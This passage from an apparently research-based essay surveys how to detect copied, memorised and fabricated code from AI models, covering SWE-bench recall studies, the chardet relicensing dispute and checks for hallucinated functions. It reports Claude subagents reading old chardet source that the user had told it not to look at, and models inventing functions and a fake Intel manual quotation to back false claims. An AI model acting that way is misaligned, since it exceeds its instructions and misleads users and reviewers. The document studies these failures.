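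Gistify ran every listed input, which had some of this effect. Among cases with at least one success, GPT-5-mini's files in SWE-agent passed an average of 49 percent of the tests, compared with 89 percent for GPT-5's. Some of the failures are presumably ordinary bugs, but a check on one input would have missed many of them.

More hidden tests can help separate working implementations from fakes, but not copies from competent rewrites. In the formula, p is zero for any correct reimplementation, so no number of inputs will reveal one. The rewritten `load_settings`, which reads a settings file with different library calls, would pass any number of hidden tests on ordinary files.

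### Code the model remembers

The same program can be written in many ways, so matching text seems to be better evidence of origin than matching behaviour. It is still not conclusive, because a model could reproduce a line of `flask` or `requests` from memory. Models have trained on a lot of public code, and five of Gistify's six repositories are popular projects that also appear in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents fix real bugs reported on GitHub.

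In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) measured how much models could recall of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks. They gave ten models a project's name and a bug report, but none of the project's files, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct path in 76 percent of cases, and in 70 percent when the report didn't mention a path or an import. On popular projects outside SWE-bench, the best models reached about 55 percent.

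In another experiment, the model had to write the functions that each fix had changed, given the bug report, the functions' names and the rest of the file. The score was the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occur in the real fixed code. Claude 4 Opus scored 34.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2 percent on mostly newer bugs from the same projects, and 13.9 percent on other popular projects. General programming skill should have helped about equally on all three, so the gap suggests recall.

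The researchers also gave models only the code just before the lines a fix had changed and had them continue it. Depending on the model, at least one continuation matched the real fix exactly in 11.7 to 31.6 percent of tasks. This result is harder to interpret because a changed passage can be one predictable line and the experiment had no comparison set of new tasks.

Newer models recall these tasks too. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people reveal each bug report piece by piece to a model without access to the repository, and check its output for details it couldn't yet have seen. They found clear signs of recall in more than 65 percent of the tasks for every model. In more than 18 percent, the model produced specifics of the fix or its tests.

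### Altering a repository to separate reading from recall

Chen and colleagues then came close to running the counterfactual test. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, gives an agent an altered repository that behaves exactly like the original. The system rewords the bug report, renames the project's own files, classes and functions, changes the order of definitions, and rewrites the code around the bug without fixing it. The renaming is consistent, so if `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, "Query" becomes "Ledger" in every other name that contains it. The system changes the names in the agent's commands back to the originals before running them.

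An agent that works from the files in front of it should do about as well as before, whereas one that relies on remembered names and locations should do worse. All four models did worse on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Solved, original repository | Solved, altered repository |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
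| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Gemini's figures come from the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the others. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2.

But the altered repository could simply be harder to work in, because names carry information. A programmer who has never seen the project can guess what a `QuerySet` does and may well be misled by `LedgerSuite`. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that appeared after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) in both versions. That favours recall as the explanation, though not very strongly, because a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could have masked a difference that small.

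The amount of work the agents did is better evidence. On the new tasks, the alterations made GPT-5.4-mini process 22 percent more text, compared with 255 percent more on SWE-bench Verified. In one task from Django, a web framework, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the altered one, but submitted the same fix both times. It seems to have known where to look in the original and to have had to search in the altered version.

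These experiments measure success at fixing bugs, so they don't show whether any particular line came from the repository. The same renaming would test extraction more directly. If `QuerySet` appeared in a file extracted from a repository that contains only `LedgerSuite`, the model would almost certainly have written it from memory.

### Matches that need no copying

Code can match an original by coincidence, even if the model neither read nor recalled it. Many programmers asked for a function that returns a user's full name would write the same two lines. If an independent author had an even chance of writing each line exactly as in the original, three lines would all match one time in eight, and 20 lines about one time in a million. Real lines aren't independent of one another, so long coincidental matches are more likely than this estimate suggests, but they are still much less likely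 than short ones.

An analysis by SWE-bench (2025) measured how often exact matches occur when the agent isn't supposed to have the answer. A script checked whether each submitted fix contained the human fix word for word, ignoring comments and unrelated files. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7 percent did, or about 34 of 500, and no normal submission exceeded 13 percent. Fixes are often short, so some of these matches are probably coincidence and some recall, but the match rate can't separate the two.

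One submission's exact-match rate of 78.7 percent looked like cheating, but the submission contained 2,236 answers instead of 500, and only 16 of the relevant 500 were exact matches. According to SWE-bench, the most plausible explanation is that someone accidentally included the human fixes among the other answers. The high rate was good evidence that copying had happened, but not that a model had done it.

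### Token similarity and the four types of clone

Plagiarism detectors compare the structure of programs, so new variable names don't hide a copy from them. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, describe the two best-known tools. JPlag turns each program into a sequence of syntactic tokens, such as "assignment" or "function call", without names, comments or layout. It then finds runs of tokens that both programs contain and ignores those below a minimum length, by default 12 tokens for Python. The result for program A is:

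similarity of A to B = tokens of A inside shared runs ÷ all tokens of A

The similarity percentage depends on which program's length is the denominator. If a program of 1,000 tokens shares 500 with one of 10,000, the similarity is 50 percent of the first program and 5 percent of the second. People report either the average or the maximum of the two. MOSS, the other tool, converts short overlapping sequences from each program into numbers (hashes), keeps a selection of them as the program's fingerprint, and compares the fingerprints.

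Researchers sort copied or equivalent code into four types of clone. For `total_price`, they would look like this:

| Type | Difference from the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments at most | The same five lines with an added comment |
| 2 | Names as well | `amount` in place of `price` |
| 3 | Some statements added, changed or removed | The `assert` line is missing |
| 4 | Same function, different structure | The body is `return (price - discount) * 1.2` |

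JPlag and MOSS target the first three clone types. A type 4 clone may be a thorough rewrite of the original or the work of someone who never saw it, and a low score is normal in both cases. A model can also produce a type 4 clone from its training data. Moumoula and colleagues cite research by Meeus and colleagues showing that code models sometimes reproduce the logic of training code in different text, which overlap measures don't detect.

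### The chardet dispute

In March 2026, a token-similarity score became the main evidence in a public dispute about chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released version 1.0 in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute the code as long as modified versions keep the same licence. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained the library since 2012, rewrote it with Anthropic's Claude and put the new version under the permissive MIT licence. Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy* dates the release of this version, 7.0.0, to 2 March 2026. Two days later, Pilgrim opened a public complaint titled "No right to relicense this project".

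*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reproduces Pilgrim's objection that the maintainers "had ample exposure to the originally licensed code". He argued that the rewrite therefore wasn't a clean-room implementation, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights. In a clean-room implementation, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team writes new code from the specification without seeing the original. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) gives the example of Compaq, which cloned the IBM BIOS this way in 1982.

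Blanchard replied that a clean room is "a means to an end, not the end itself", and that one should judge independence by the finished code. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, he reports a maximum JPlag similarity of 1.3 percent between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 and an average of 0.04 percent. The tool found three matches totalling 47 tokens: import statements, the set-up of command-line options, and a list of language codes that resembled a series of unrelated assignments. He also points to a difference in architecture, since the old library ran many detectors in parallel, each keeping its own running score, while the new one passes the text through a fixed sequence of stages.

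His account also describes Claude's contact with the old code. He started from an empty repository and told Claude not to look at the old source. On the first day, a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task) tried twice to look for the old repository on his computer, and he blocked it. He then had Claude read three old files for their classifications and language data; he says these files were wholly or mostly his own work. Two days after he committed the new detection engine, subagents fetched and read all of `universaldetector.py`, about 567 lines, without his asking. He calls this "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid". By his count, he had written 510 of those lines and Pilgrim 32. According to the transcripts, Claude never opened the files with the old detection algorithms.

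But Claude could also recall chardet from training. Without access to any files, it described the library's design in detail and got some of it wrong. It gave the names `ME_ONE`, `ME_TWO` and `ME_THREE` to states that are plain numbers in the real code. Errors like these are evidence of recall, since a model reading the file would be unlikely to make them.

The JPlag result is strong evidence against wholesale copying with new names, but much weaker evidence that the old code had no influence. In one of Blanchard's own comparisons, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 have an average similarity of only 3.3 percent, although the detection code carried over unchanged, because the newer version added a huge amount of other code. Their maximum similarity was 80 percent, so the maximum of 1.3 percent for version 7.0.0 is the more informative of his two figures. Corbet also notes that a translation of chardet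 into Lisp would score very low, but most people would say it came from the original.

Blanchard also compared his design with encoding detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM, and argues that they all arrived at similar techniques. Such comparisons help show which features the task itself tends to produce. But he compared the designs by description and did not measure how closely each program resembles the old chardet.

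The counterfactual test has different results for different parts of the new version. Blanchard told Claude to match the way version 6.0.0 sorts encodings into eras, so a different classification in 6.0.0 would have changed the new code. The tables of substitute characters are also the same in both versions, but encoding standards largely determine them, so any correct program would have much the same entries. Nobody can say how the detection engine would have turned out if Claude had never trained on chardet.

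None of this settles the copyright question, which is whether protected expression from the old work survives in the new one. Code can depend on a source without containing any of its protected expression. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, who saw no basis so far for concluding that version 7.0.0 must use the LGPL and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material that persisted in it. Blanchard notes that no court has ruled on an AI-assisted reimplementation. On 24 March, chardet changed its licence again, to the even more permissive 0BSD.

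### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original at hand

To find out what a low score shows about origin, Moumoula and colleagues produced rewrites whose origin they knew. They chose six copyleft Python projects of roughly 900 to 10,000 lines each, including a face-swapping tool, a speech generator and a program that sets up private networks. For each project, an operator opened a copy, pasted in a prompt telling a coding agent to rewrite it, and typed "Continue" whenever the agent stopped early. In a second session, the agent repaired its rewrite until it passed five or six checks comparing the rewrite's output with the original's. The agent had access to the original throughout, and the operator never edited the code.

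For 15 of the rewrites, five agents worked on the face-swapping tool under three different prompts. Median similarity to the original was 64 percent when the agents were asked to use new names in the same file layout, 51 percent when they were also asked to use a different programming style, and 22 percent when they were asked to redesign the tool from the ground up. Results for two of the five agents didn't follow this pattern. All 15 rewrites passed the checks after repair, and the initial rewriting took a median of 18 minutes.

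The other 54 rewrites used the ground-up prompt three times for each combination of six projects and three agents (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus). The scores are average JPlag similarities, in percent:

| Project | Median | Lowest | Highest | Rewrites below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algo | 6.8 | 2.2 | 48.2 | 7 of 9 |
| Deep-Live-Cam | 9.1 | 1.8 | 29.4 | 7 of 9 |
| PDFMathTranslate | 11.1 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 9 of 9 |
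| AgenticSeek | 14.0 | 5.7 | 28.3 | 8 of 9 |
| ChatTTS | 16.5 | 9.1 | 36.7 | 7 of 9 |
| Heretic | 26.0 | 5.5 | 80.4 | 4 of 9 |

Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25 percent, and 34 of these also passed the checks. The premise that derived code still resembles its source is therefore false for most of these rewrites, at least as JPlag measures resemblance. The checks were fairly loose, since they ran only 20 to 58 percent of the original projects' lines.

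Runs with identical instructions could score very differently. Three runs of Claude on Algo scored 48.2, 2.2 and 38.7 percent. In 7 of the 18 combinations of project and agent, the three runs fell on both sides of 25 percent. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61 percent of the variance, the project for 14 percent, particular pairings of project and agent for 25 percent, and the agent for 0.1 percent. This is about what one would expect if neither project nor agent affected the scores. With 18 groups of three runs, differences between repeated runs have 36 of the 53 degrees of freedom, so they would account for about 68 percent of the variance in purely random scores.

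Some of the variation arose because original files sometimes remained alongside the new ones, as in the Heretic run that scored 80.4 percent, and because some agents restructured the code again when they only had to repair it. But repetition still accounted for more than half of the variance when the researchers left out Heretic or used the scores from before the repairs.

Anyone who wants a low score can therefore try again. In all 18 combinations, the lowest of the three runs scored no higher than 17.2 percent. Someone who reads a single published score can't tell how many runs came before it. Moumoula and colleagues recommend asking for the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them.

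These results also limit how strongly a low score can favour independence. About 78 percent of the ground-up rewrites scored below 25 percent. Even if independent code always scored that low, the likelihood ratio in favour of independence would be only 1 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3. That would move someone from even odds to a 56 percent probability of independence. A score below 5 percent can be stronger evidence, with a ratio of up to 9, because only six of the 54 rewrites scored that low.

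Chardet's maximum of 1.3 percent is lower than the average score of any of the 69 rewrites, so it's better evidence than a typical low score. Moumoula and colleagues still consider it compatible with either origin, because rewrites of different projects are up to 10.5 percent similar to each other, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own originals. Their projects may also be a poor guide to chardet, because most rely heavily on machine-learning libraries, whereas much of chardet's value is in its own algorithms.

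Unrelated code in this study never scored above 10.5 percent, so a score of 60 or 80 percent is strong evidence of copying, though it doesn't show who copied from whom.

The researchers then looked for traces that might survive a rewrite. They recorded which outside libraries each project imports and a fingerprint of its distinctive strings, numbers, function names and settings. On average, the rewrites kept 54 percent of the original's imports and 48 percent of its fingerprint, while unrelated projects had 10 percent of the imports and 13 percent of the fingerprint. Most people would take that difference as a sign of common origin.

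The overlap in imports mostly reflected the shared task. For example, any face-swapping tool needs much the same image and face-recognition libraries. For each project, one of the researchers wrote an independent program from a specification, and these programs also had 54 percent of the original's imports. On a slightly different fingerprint, the independent programs matched 50 percent of the items and the rewrites matched 45 percent.

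The AUC is a standard measure of how well a signal separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen rewrite has a higher value than a randomly chosen independent program, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.45 for imports (uncertainty range 0.28 to 0.65) and 0.40 for the fingerprint (0.15 to 0.67). The ranges are wide because there were only six independent programs, so a weak signal could exist.

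The independent programs are also the weakest part of the study. Their author had read the originals and extended the programs after seeing the first results. Each program had to have zero JPlag similarity to its original, which may have forced unnatural choices. Still, the comparison shows that a detector tested only on unrelated projects may be detecting a shared task rather than a shared origin. For Algo, all nine rewrites matched more of the fingerprint than the independent program did, so the signal may work for some projects.

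### What a record of the process adds

In this study, only the record of each session (the prompts, logs and workspace contents) showed that the agent had the original. Moumoula and colleagues conclude that evidence about the process is worth more than evidence about the output. They recommend that anyone claiming independence keep the original out of the agent's workspace and document this. Doing so cannot remove the original from the model's training, and asking the model not to copy may not help much either. They cite a study by Colombo and colleagues of more than 70,000 Java methods from GPT-4, in which such requests had no reliable effect.

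The same log can help show that code is grounded, but it is most useful for ruling out reading. If the agent never opened `auth.py`, and no search result or command displayed its contents, then lines that match that file came from memory or coincidence. A record that the agent opened the file doesn't prove that it used the contents, because it could still have written its own version. Combined with the line-by-line check, the log can provide good evidence of derivation, such as a long match with a file that the agent opened just before writing. The evidence is stronger if the file is private or newer than the model.

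The log has to cover every route by which text can reach the model. In the chardet rewrite, subagents got the old file through a tool connected to GitHub, so a record of files opened on Blanchard's own computer would not have included it. The order of events also matters, because his argument about the detection engine depends on the commit history, which dates the engine to two days before the old file entered the model's context.

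Even a complete log only links files to a session, so someone still has to infer which lines came from which file. If the agent copies by reference, it gives the location of the code it wants and a program pastes it. The log then records the origin of every pasted line, so no one has to infer it.

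## Why plausible fabrications escape detection

Most generated code arrives without a record of where its lines came from, so people rely on the checks that software projects already use. These are parsing, sometimes type checking, tests, and finally review by a person or another model. Each check compares the code with something different and misses any fabrication that doesn't conflict with it.

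Suppose a model writes this function, which uses pandas, a Python library for tables of data:

```python
import pandas

def load_prices(path):
    """Safe to call while another program is writing the file."""
    try:
        return pandas.read_csv(path)
    except pandas.errors.EmptyDataError:
        return pandas.empty_frame()
```

The two fabrications here are `empty_frame`, which does not exist in pandas, and the description's claim that the function can safely read a file while another program is writing it. Nothing in the code makes that safe. The parser accepts the function because its syntax is correct. A type checker with a list of pandas functions would flag `empty_frame`, but a test with an ordinary price file would pass, because Python looks up `empty_frame` only when the file is empty. The parser, type checker and test would all miss the false safety claim because none of them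 checks descriptions.

| Check | What it compares the code with | A fabrication it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The language's grammar | A well-formed call to an invented function |
| Type checker | Declared names and data types | A false claim in a comment |
| Test suite | Expected results on chosen inputs | An invented call that no test reaches |
| Another model as judge | What that model can see or remember | An invented module with a convincing name |
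| The model's own uncertainty | The probabilities of its tokens | An invented name that the model thought very likely |
| Human reviewer | What the reviewer knows or looks up | An invented function in an unfamiliar library |

### Requests that nobody could meet

On an ordinary programming task, it can be hard to tell a fabrication from a bug. Dasu and colleagues avoided the problem by writing 270 requests that nobody could satisfy as stated, each with a one-sentence memo explaining why. Some ask for theoretical impossibilities, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name plausible things that don't exist, including packages, library functions and compiler flags. A smaller group contains misspelled package names and altered versions of classic problems. Another 91 requests are controls, which differ from the impossible ones by a small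 edit that makes them solvable.

The researchers gave all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models hallucinated on 54 percent of the impossible requests and refused 31 percent. They gave grounded answers to the other 15 percent, for example by correcting a misspelled name. MiniMax-M3 hallucinated least, on 23 percent, and CodeLlama 7B most, on 90 percent. Across all models, only one of the 1,547 answers to the controls was a wrongful refusal.

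Two-thirds of the hallucinations had no caveat. In another 19 percent, the model said that the task might be impossible or the package might not exist, and then wrote the code anyway. One task was to write code that relied on the false assumption that 64-byte writes are atomic on x86-64 processors, meaning that other cores can never see a half-finished write. gpt-oss 120B built a data structure on this assumption and invented a quotation from Intel's manual to support it, so a reviewer could not have caught the error just by checking for a citation.

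The wording of a request also seemed to matter. Models hallucinated on 64 percent of the requests presented as examples for internal documentation and 43 percent of those presented as coming from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so other differences between the requests could explain part of this gap.

In most of these requests the user named the fictional thing, so the 54 percent mainly measures how often models go along with a false premise. The hallucination rate was 5 percent on the controls, which are closer to ordinary use.

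### Where the fabrications would surface

Dasu and colleagues sorted these hallucinations into their syntactic, semantic and factual levels, according to the earliest stage that would catch each one. In `load_prices`, the call to `empty_frame` is semantic and the safety promise is factual. The figures are percentages of the hallucinations in each row:

| Type of request | Syntactic | Semantic | Factual | No code |
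|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibility | 1 | 4 | 80 | 15 |
| Plausible but nonexistent thing | 2 | 77 | 18 | 2 |
| All, including controls | 2 | 47 | 43 | 8 |

A parser would therefore catch almost none of the hallucinations. A perfect check of packages, imports and calls would catch about half, but would still miss the 43 percent that are factual hallucinations. A model assigned these labels by reading the responses, so they are predictions about what the code would do. They seem reliable, since the researchers labelled 30 hallucinations by hand and agreed with the model on 29.

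Tests don't help much with factual hallucinations. A model could answer the stream-counting request by storing every distinct item in a set and claiming that the program uses fixed memory. The count would be right on every test, and someone would have to measure memory use on longer and longer streams to show that the claim is false. The error in the code for atomic writes is even harder to catch by testing, because the code fails only when two cores access the same data at the wrong moment.

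The 43 percent depends heavily on the mix of requests. Programmers seldom ask for something that a theorem rules out. Among requests for nonexistent packages and features, the factual share was only 18 percent. In those cases, the model typically wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it. Checking the imports would find nothing wrong, because every import is real.

### Model size

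Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks, but the improvement was smaller for things that merely don't exist. The table shows hallucination rates in percent:

| Model size | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent things | All impossible requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 4 | 84 | 88 | 77 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49 | 71 | 51 |
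| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32 | 61 | 40 |

The rank correlation between size and hallucination rate was −0.71 for theoretical impossibilities and −0.47 for nonexistent things. The second correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

A likely reason is that a model can learn a general result, such as the limits on counting with fixed memory, from many textbooks and apply it to a new request, but hardly any training text states that a particular package does not exist. To recognise a fictional name, a model must either have learned nearly all the real names or treat any name it has never seen as doubtful.

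The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so some of the improvement may come from better training rather than size. The researchers also ran all the models up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form, which may have made them slightly worse. gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B share a training recipe, so comparing them better isolates the effect of size. Both hallucinated on 46 percent of the impossible requests. On requests involving nonexistent things, the larger model hallucinated 80 percent of the time and the smaller one 79 percent.

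MiniMax-M3 was the exception, with a rate of 31 percent on nonexistent things. It reasoned at great length before answering, and on 28 of the 361 requests it used up its output allowance without answering. With eight times the allowance, it still failed to finish five of them. Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models, so the leading commercial ones may do considerably better.

### Type checkers and their ceiling

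Many fabrications involve names that don't exist, so static analysis, which checks code without running it, is an obvious defence. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested it on Python code that six models wrote for tasks requiring libraries, taken from DS-1000, Odex and BigCodeBench. They counted a program as having a library hallucination if it failed with one of their four error types.

They ran two type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, with stubs, which are files listing each library's functions and the data types these accept. As a comparison, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini whether each program would run. The table shows the percentage of library hallucinations that Pyright and o3-mini flagged:

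| Model that wrote the code | Pyright, DS-1000 | Pyright, Odex | Pyright, BigCodeBench | o3-mini, DS-1000 | o3-mini, Odex | o3-mini, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 85 | 26 | 24 | 29 | 8 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 64 | 14 | 29 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 71 | 24 | 26 | 8 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 39 | 31 | 44 | 78 | 13 | 47 |
| Granite 3B | 52 | 36 | 36 | 68 | 34 | 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 30 | 27 | 45 | 2 | 15 |

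Miranda-Pena and colleagues report that static analysis with Pyright detects 14 to 85 percent of library hallucinations. Mypy did worse in most cases, detecting 3 to 70 percent.

Even these figures overstate detection, because they count faulty programs that a tool flagged for an unrelated reason. The researchers examined a sample of about 200 failures from each benchmark by hand. On DS-1000, at least one of the two type checkers flagged 57 percent of the sample but identified the actual problem in only 38 percent. On Odex the figures were 19 and 4 percent, and on BigCodeBench 23 and 10 percent.

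They also judged whether a better static tool could have caught each failure, and estimated that it could have caught 77 percent of those on DS-1000, 70.5 percent on Odex and 48.5 percent on BigCodeBench. The remaining failures depend on information outside the code. For example, a program may filter a table and then fail because no rows are left. A type checker can infer that the variable is a table, but not that it will be empty.

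In many other cases, the request was ambiguous or the test was faulty or too narrow. For example, a request might not say whether a function should return a table or an array, so the program crashed when it returned one and the test expected the other. These problems account for about 52 percent of the BigCodeBench sample, compared with 20 percent for DS-1000. The ceiling on BigCodeBench is therefore low largely because many of the supposed hallucinations weren't fabrications.

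Current tools fall short of the ceiling mostly because it is hard to follow data through a program. In pandas, an operation can return one type of object for a single column and another for two columns, and a type checker may fail to determine which was returned. Stubs can also be too vague. NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list, but the stub doesn't specify dimensions, so the tools accept a list of pairs.

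The study reports a precision of 1 for nonexistent features in almost every case, meaning that every flag was right, but this figure must leave out the working programs that were wrongly flagged. Over errors of all kinds, Pyright's precision was as low as 0.28, so up to 72 percent of the programs it flagged had no error. If the calculation for nonexistent features includes only programs that contain one, false alarms are almost impossible. There is still good reason to expect high precision from a lookup, because a tool with a complete list of a library's names shouldn't flag a real one.

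As a judge, o3-mini detected fewer hallucinations than Pyright in 12 of the 18 combinations and more in five. It did best on code from the two smallest models and was poor at detecting invented imports. But its predictions of failure were more reliable, with a precision of 0.55 to 0.95 over all errors.

All of this code came from models that were old or small by 2026 standards. Newer models may make fewer simple naming mistakes, and the mistakes that remain could then be harder for a type checker to find.

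### Another model as judge

Newer judges are much better than o3-mini. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Delulu*, tested eight of them on 1,951 pairs of code completions in seven languages. Each pair consists of real code from GitHub and a copy in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had replaced one method, argument, variable or import with a plausible invention. The researchers ran both versions to confirm that the original worked and the copy failed with the expected error. A judge saw the two versions separately and got credit only for accepting the real one and rejecting the fake. The table gives the percentage of pairs that five of the judges got right:

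| Judge | All pairs | Invented imports | Undefined variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.1 | 83.4 | 98.1 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 88.2 | 75.4 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8 | 67.9 | 94.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9 | 65.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3 | 48.7 | 58.0 |

Undefined variables were the easiest category for every judge because all the evidence is in the file. Rejecting an invented import requires knowledge of what the real package contains. Erfanian and colleagues write that imports were the hardest category for all eight judges, but their figures show this for only five.

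These pairs are harder than average because the researchers kept only those that had misled a panel of four models. GPT-5.2-Codex was on that panel, so its score probably understates its ability relative to Claude Opus 4.5. But the researchers deliberately left out fabrications that run without an error, so running the code would expose every fake in the benchmark, provided the run reached the altered line.

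Dasu and colleagues used a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set that included many factual hallucinations. One of the researchers labelled 138 responses by hand to validate it:

| Human label | Judge: hallucination | Judge: refusal | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 47 |

The judge agreed with the human on 94 percent of the responses (Cohen's kappa 0.91) and found 42 of the 45 hallucinations. But the judge also had the memo explaining why each request was impossible. The result therefore supports the benchmark's scores but provides little evidence about whether a model could find such fabrications unaided.

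The agreement between the human and the judge may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers re-examined the human label only when it differed from the judge's. Most of the disagreements involved a real package with an invented function, such as `Jose.JWS.sign`. The human labeled five responses correct that the judge labeled hallucinated. If those are the responses with invented functions, the judge may have been right about some of them.

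*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that LLM judges also often rejected correct programs as violating their requirements. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), every judge underestimated how often human-written code was correct. Some rejected correct functions for using things that weren't visible in the code, such as parts of Java's standard library. A judge that sees only one file of a repository would have the same problem, because it couldn't tell an invented helper from a real one defined in another file.

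A model that reviews code can make up facts about that code in its comments. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a second model that looks for such comments and was tested on projects at the software company Atlassian. It had a precision and recall of 0.85, so it missed about one fabricated comment in seven.

### The model's own uncertainty

The model that wrote the code might hold some evidence that it was guessing. The usual way to measure its uncertainty at a given token is entropy:

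H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and p(v) is the probability that the model gives it. Entropy is zero if the model gives one token all the probability, and it rises as the model spreads the probability over more tokens.

But a model can be less certain about a harmless choice than about a fabrication. Suppose it gives two equally good variable names a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.69. If it gives 0.97 to an invented function name and 0.03 to a real one, the entropy is 0.13. Someone looking for high entropy would inspect the variable name and skip the invented function.

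*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tested how well a model's uncertainty predicts whether its program will pass hidden tests. It used five open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four sets of Python problems. Because one wrong token can break a program, the paper's method averages the entropy of only the five most uncertain tokens. It also measures how well ten separately generated plans agree, and counts how many of ten tests the model wrote are passed by the program.

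The combination separated correct programs from faulty ones with an AUC of 0.776 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.696 for the best earlier method. In one experiment, most of the useful evidence came from running the code. Leaving out the self-written tests lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.62, whereas leaving out entropy hardly changed it.

Entropy in the comments was misleading. Its AUC was 0.375 on one model, so comments in faulty programs tended to look more certain than those in correct ones. The AUC measures how well entropy predicts whether the program works, not whether the comments are true, but the result gives little reason to trust a comment that looks certain.

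Other research is divided on how useful these signals are. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) reports a strong negative correlation between uncertainty and correctness. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* says that token probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match the real success rate. Both can be true, because a signal may rank many programs fairly well and still be unreliable for any one of them. Gao and colleagues add that fabrication is more likely with private codebases, which the model has rarely or never seen in training.

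A simpler option is to stop whenever the model's output contains an expression of doubt, but this would have caught at most about a fifth of the hallucinations in the benchmark of impossible requests.

Researchers have also used probes to predict whether generated code is correct. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) first tested simple probes on three models with about 7 billion parameters and found that the most informative layer and token differed from model to model. It then introduced AutoProbe, which learns how much weight to give each layer and token, and found that AutoProbe beat earlier methods at predicting whether code compiles, passes its tests and is secure.

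*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found directions in a model's activations that predict incorrect code with an F1 of 0.821. An F1 score can be high simply because faults are common. If 70 percent of programs were wrong, flagging every program would score about 0.82. Pushing the activations towards correctness fixed 4 percent of wrong programs but broke 15 percent of correct ones.

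Probes may not work on unfamiliar material either. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), detectors tuned on one set of questions were no better than chance on another. Those were ordinary questions and answers, so code could be different, but the result is a reason to test a probe on the project where it will be used. Probes also need access to a model's activations, which companies with closed models don't normally provide.

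The larger problem for grounding is that most of these methods learn to predict whether code will work, so even a perfect one would not flag a working helper function that the model invented when it was supposed to only copy code.

### Human reviewers

A careful reviewer could in principle catch any of these fabrications by looking up a function, searching the repository or questioning a claim in a comment. Several recent experiments study how people review AI-written code, but there seems to be no published measurement of the share of invented code that reviewers notice.

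Much of this research concerns the effect of labels. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants rated four pieces of code, three of which contained two or four deliberate bugs. Randomly varied labels gave the author's seniority and use of AI. Seniority biased the ratings, but the AI label did not. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to compare how people read the same code with and without a label saying that an AI wrote it. The researchers took code from two open-source projects, as it stood before October 2021, and inserted faults. People spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinise it differently.

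*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists further experiments, including one by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted or rejected correct and incorrect changes labelled as human or AI work. Deliberate bugs of this kind are an imperfect substitute for fabrications. A reviewer can often find a wrong loop boundary by reading the code closely, but has to know pandas or look up `empty_frame` to discover that it doesn't exist. A name that follows the library's conventions gives the reviewer no particular reason to check.

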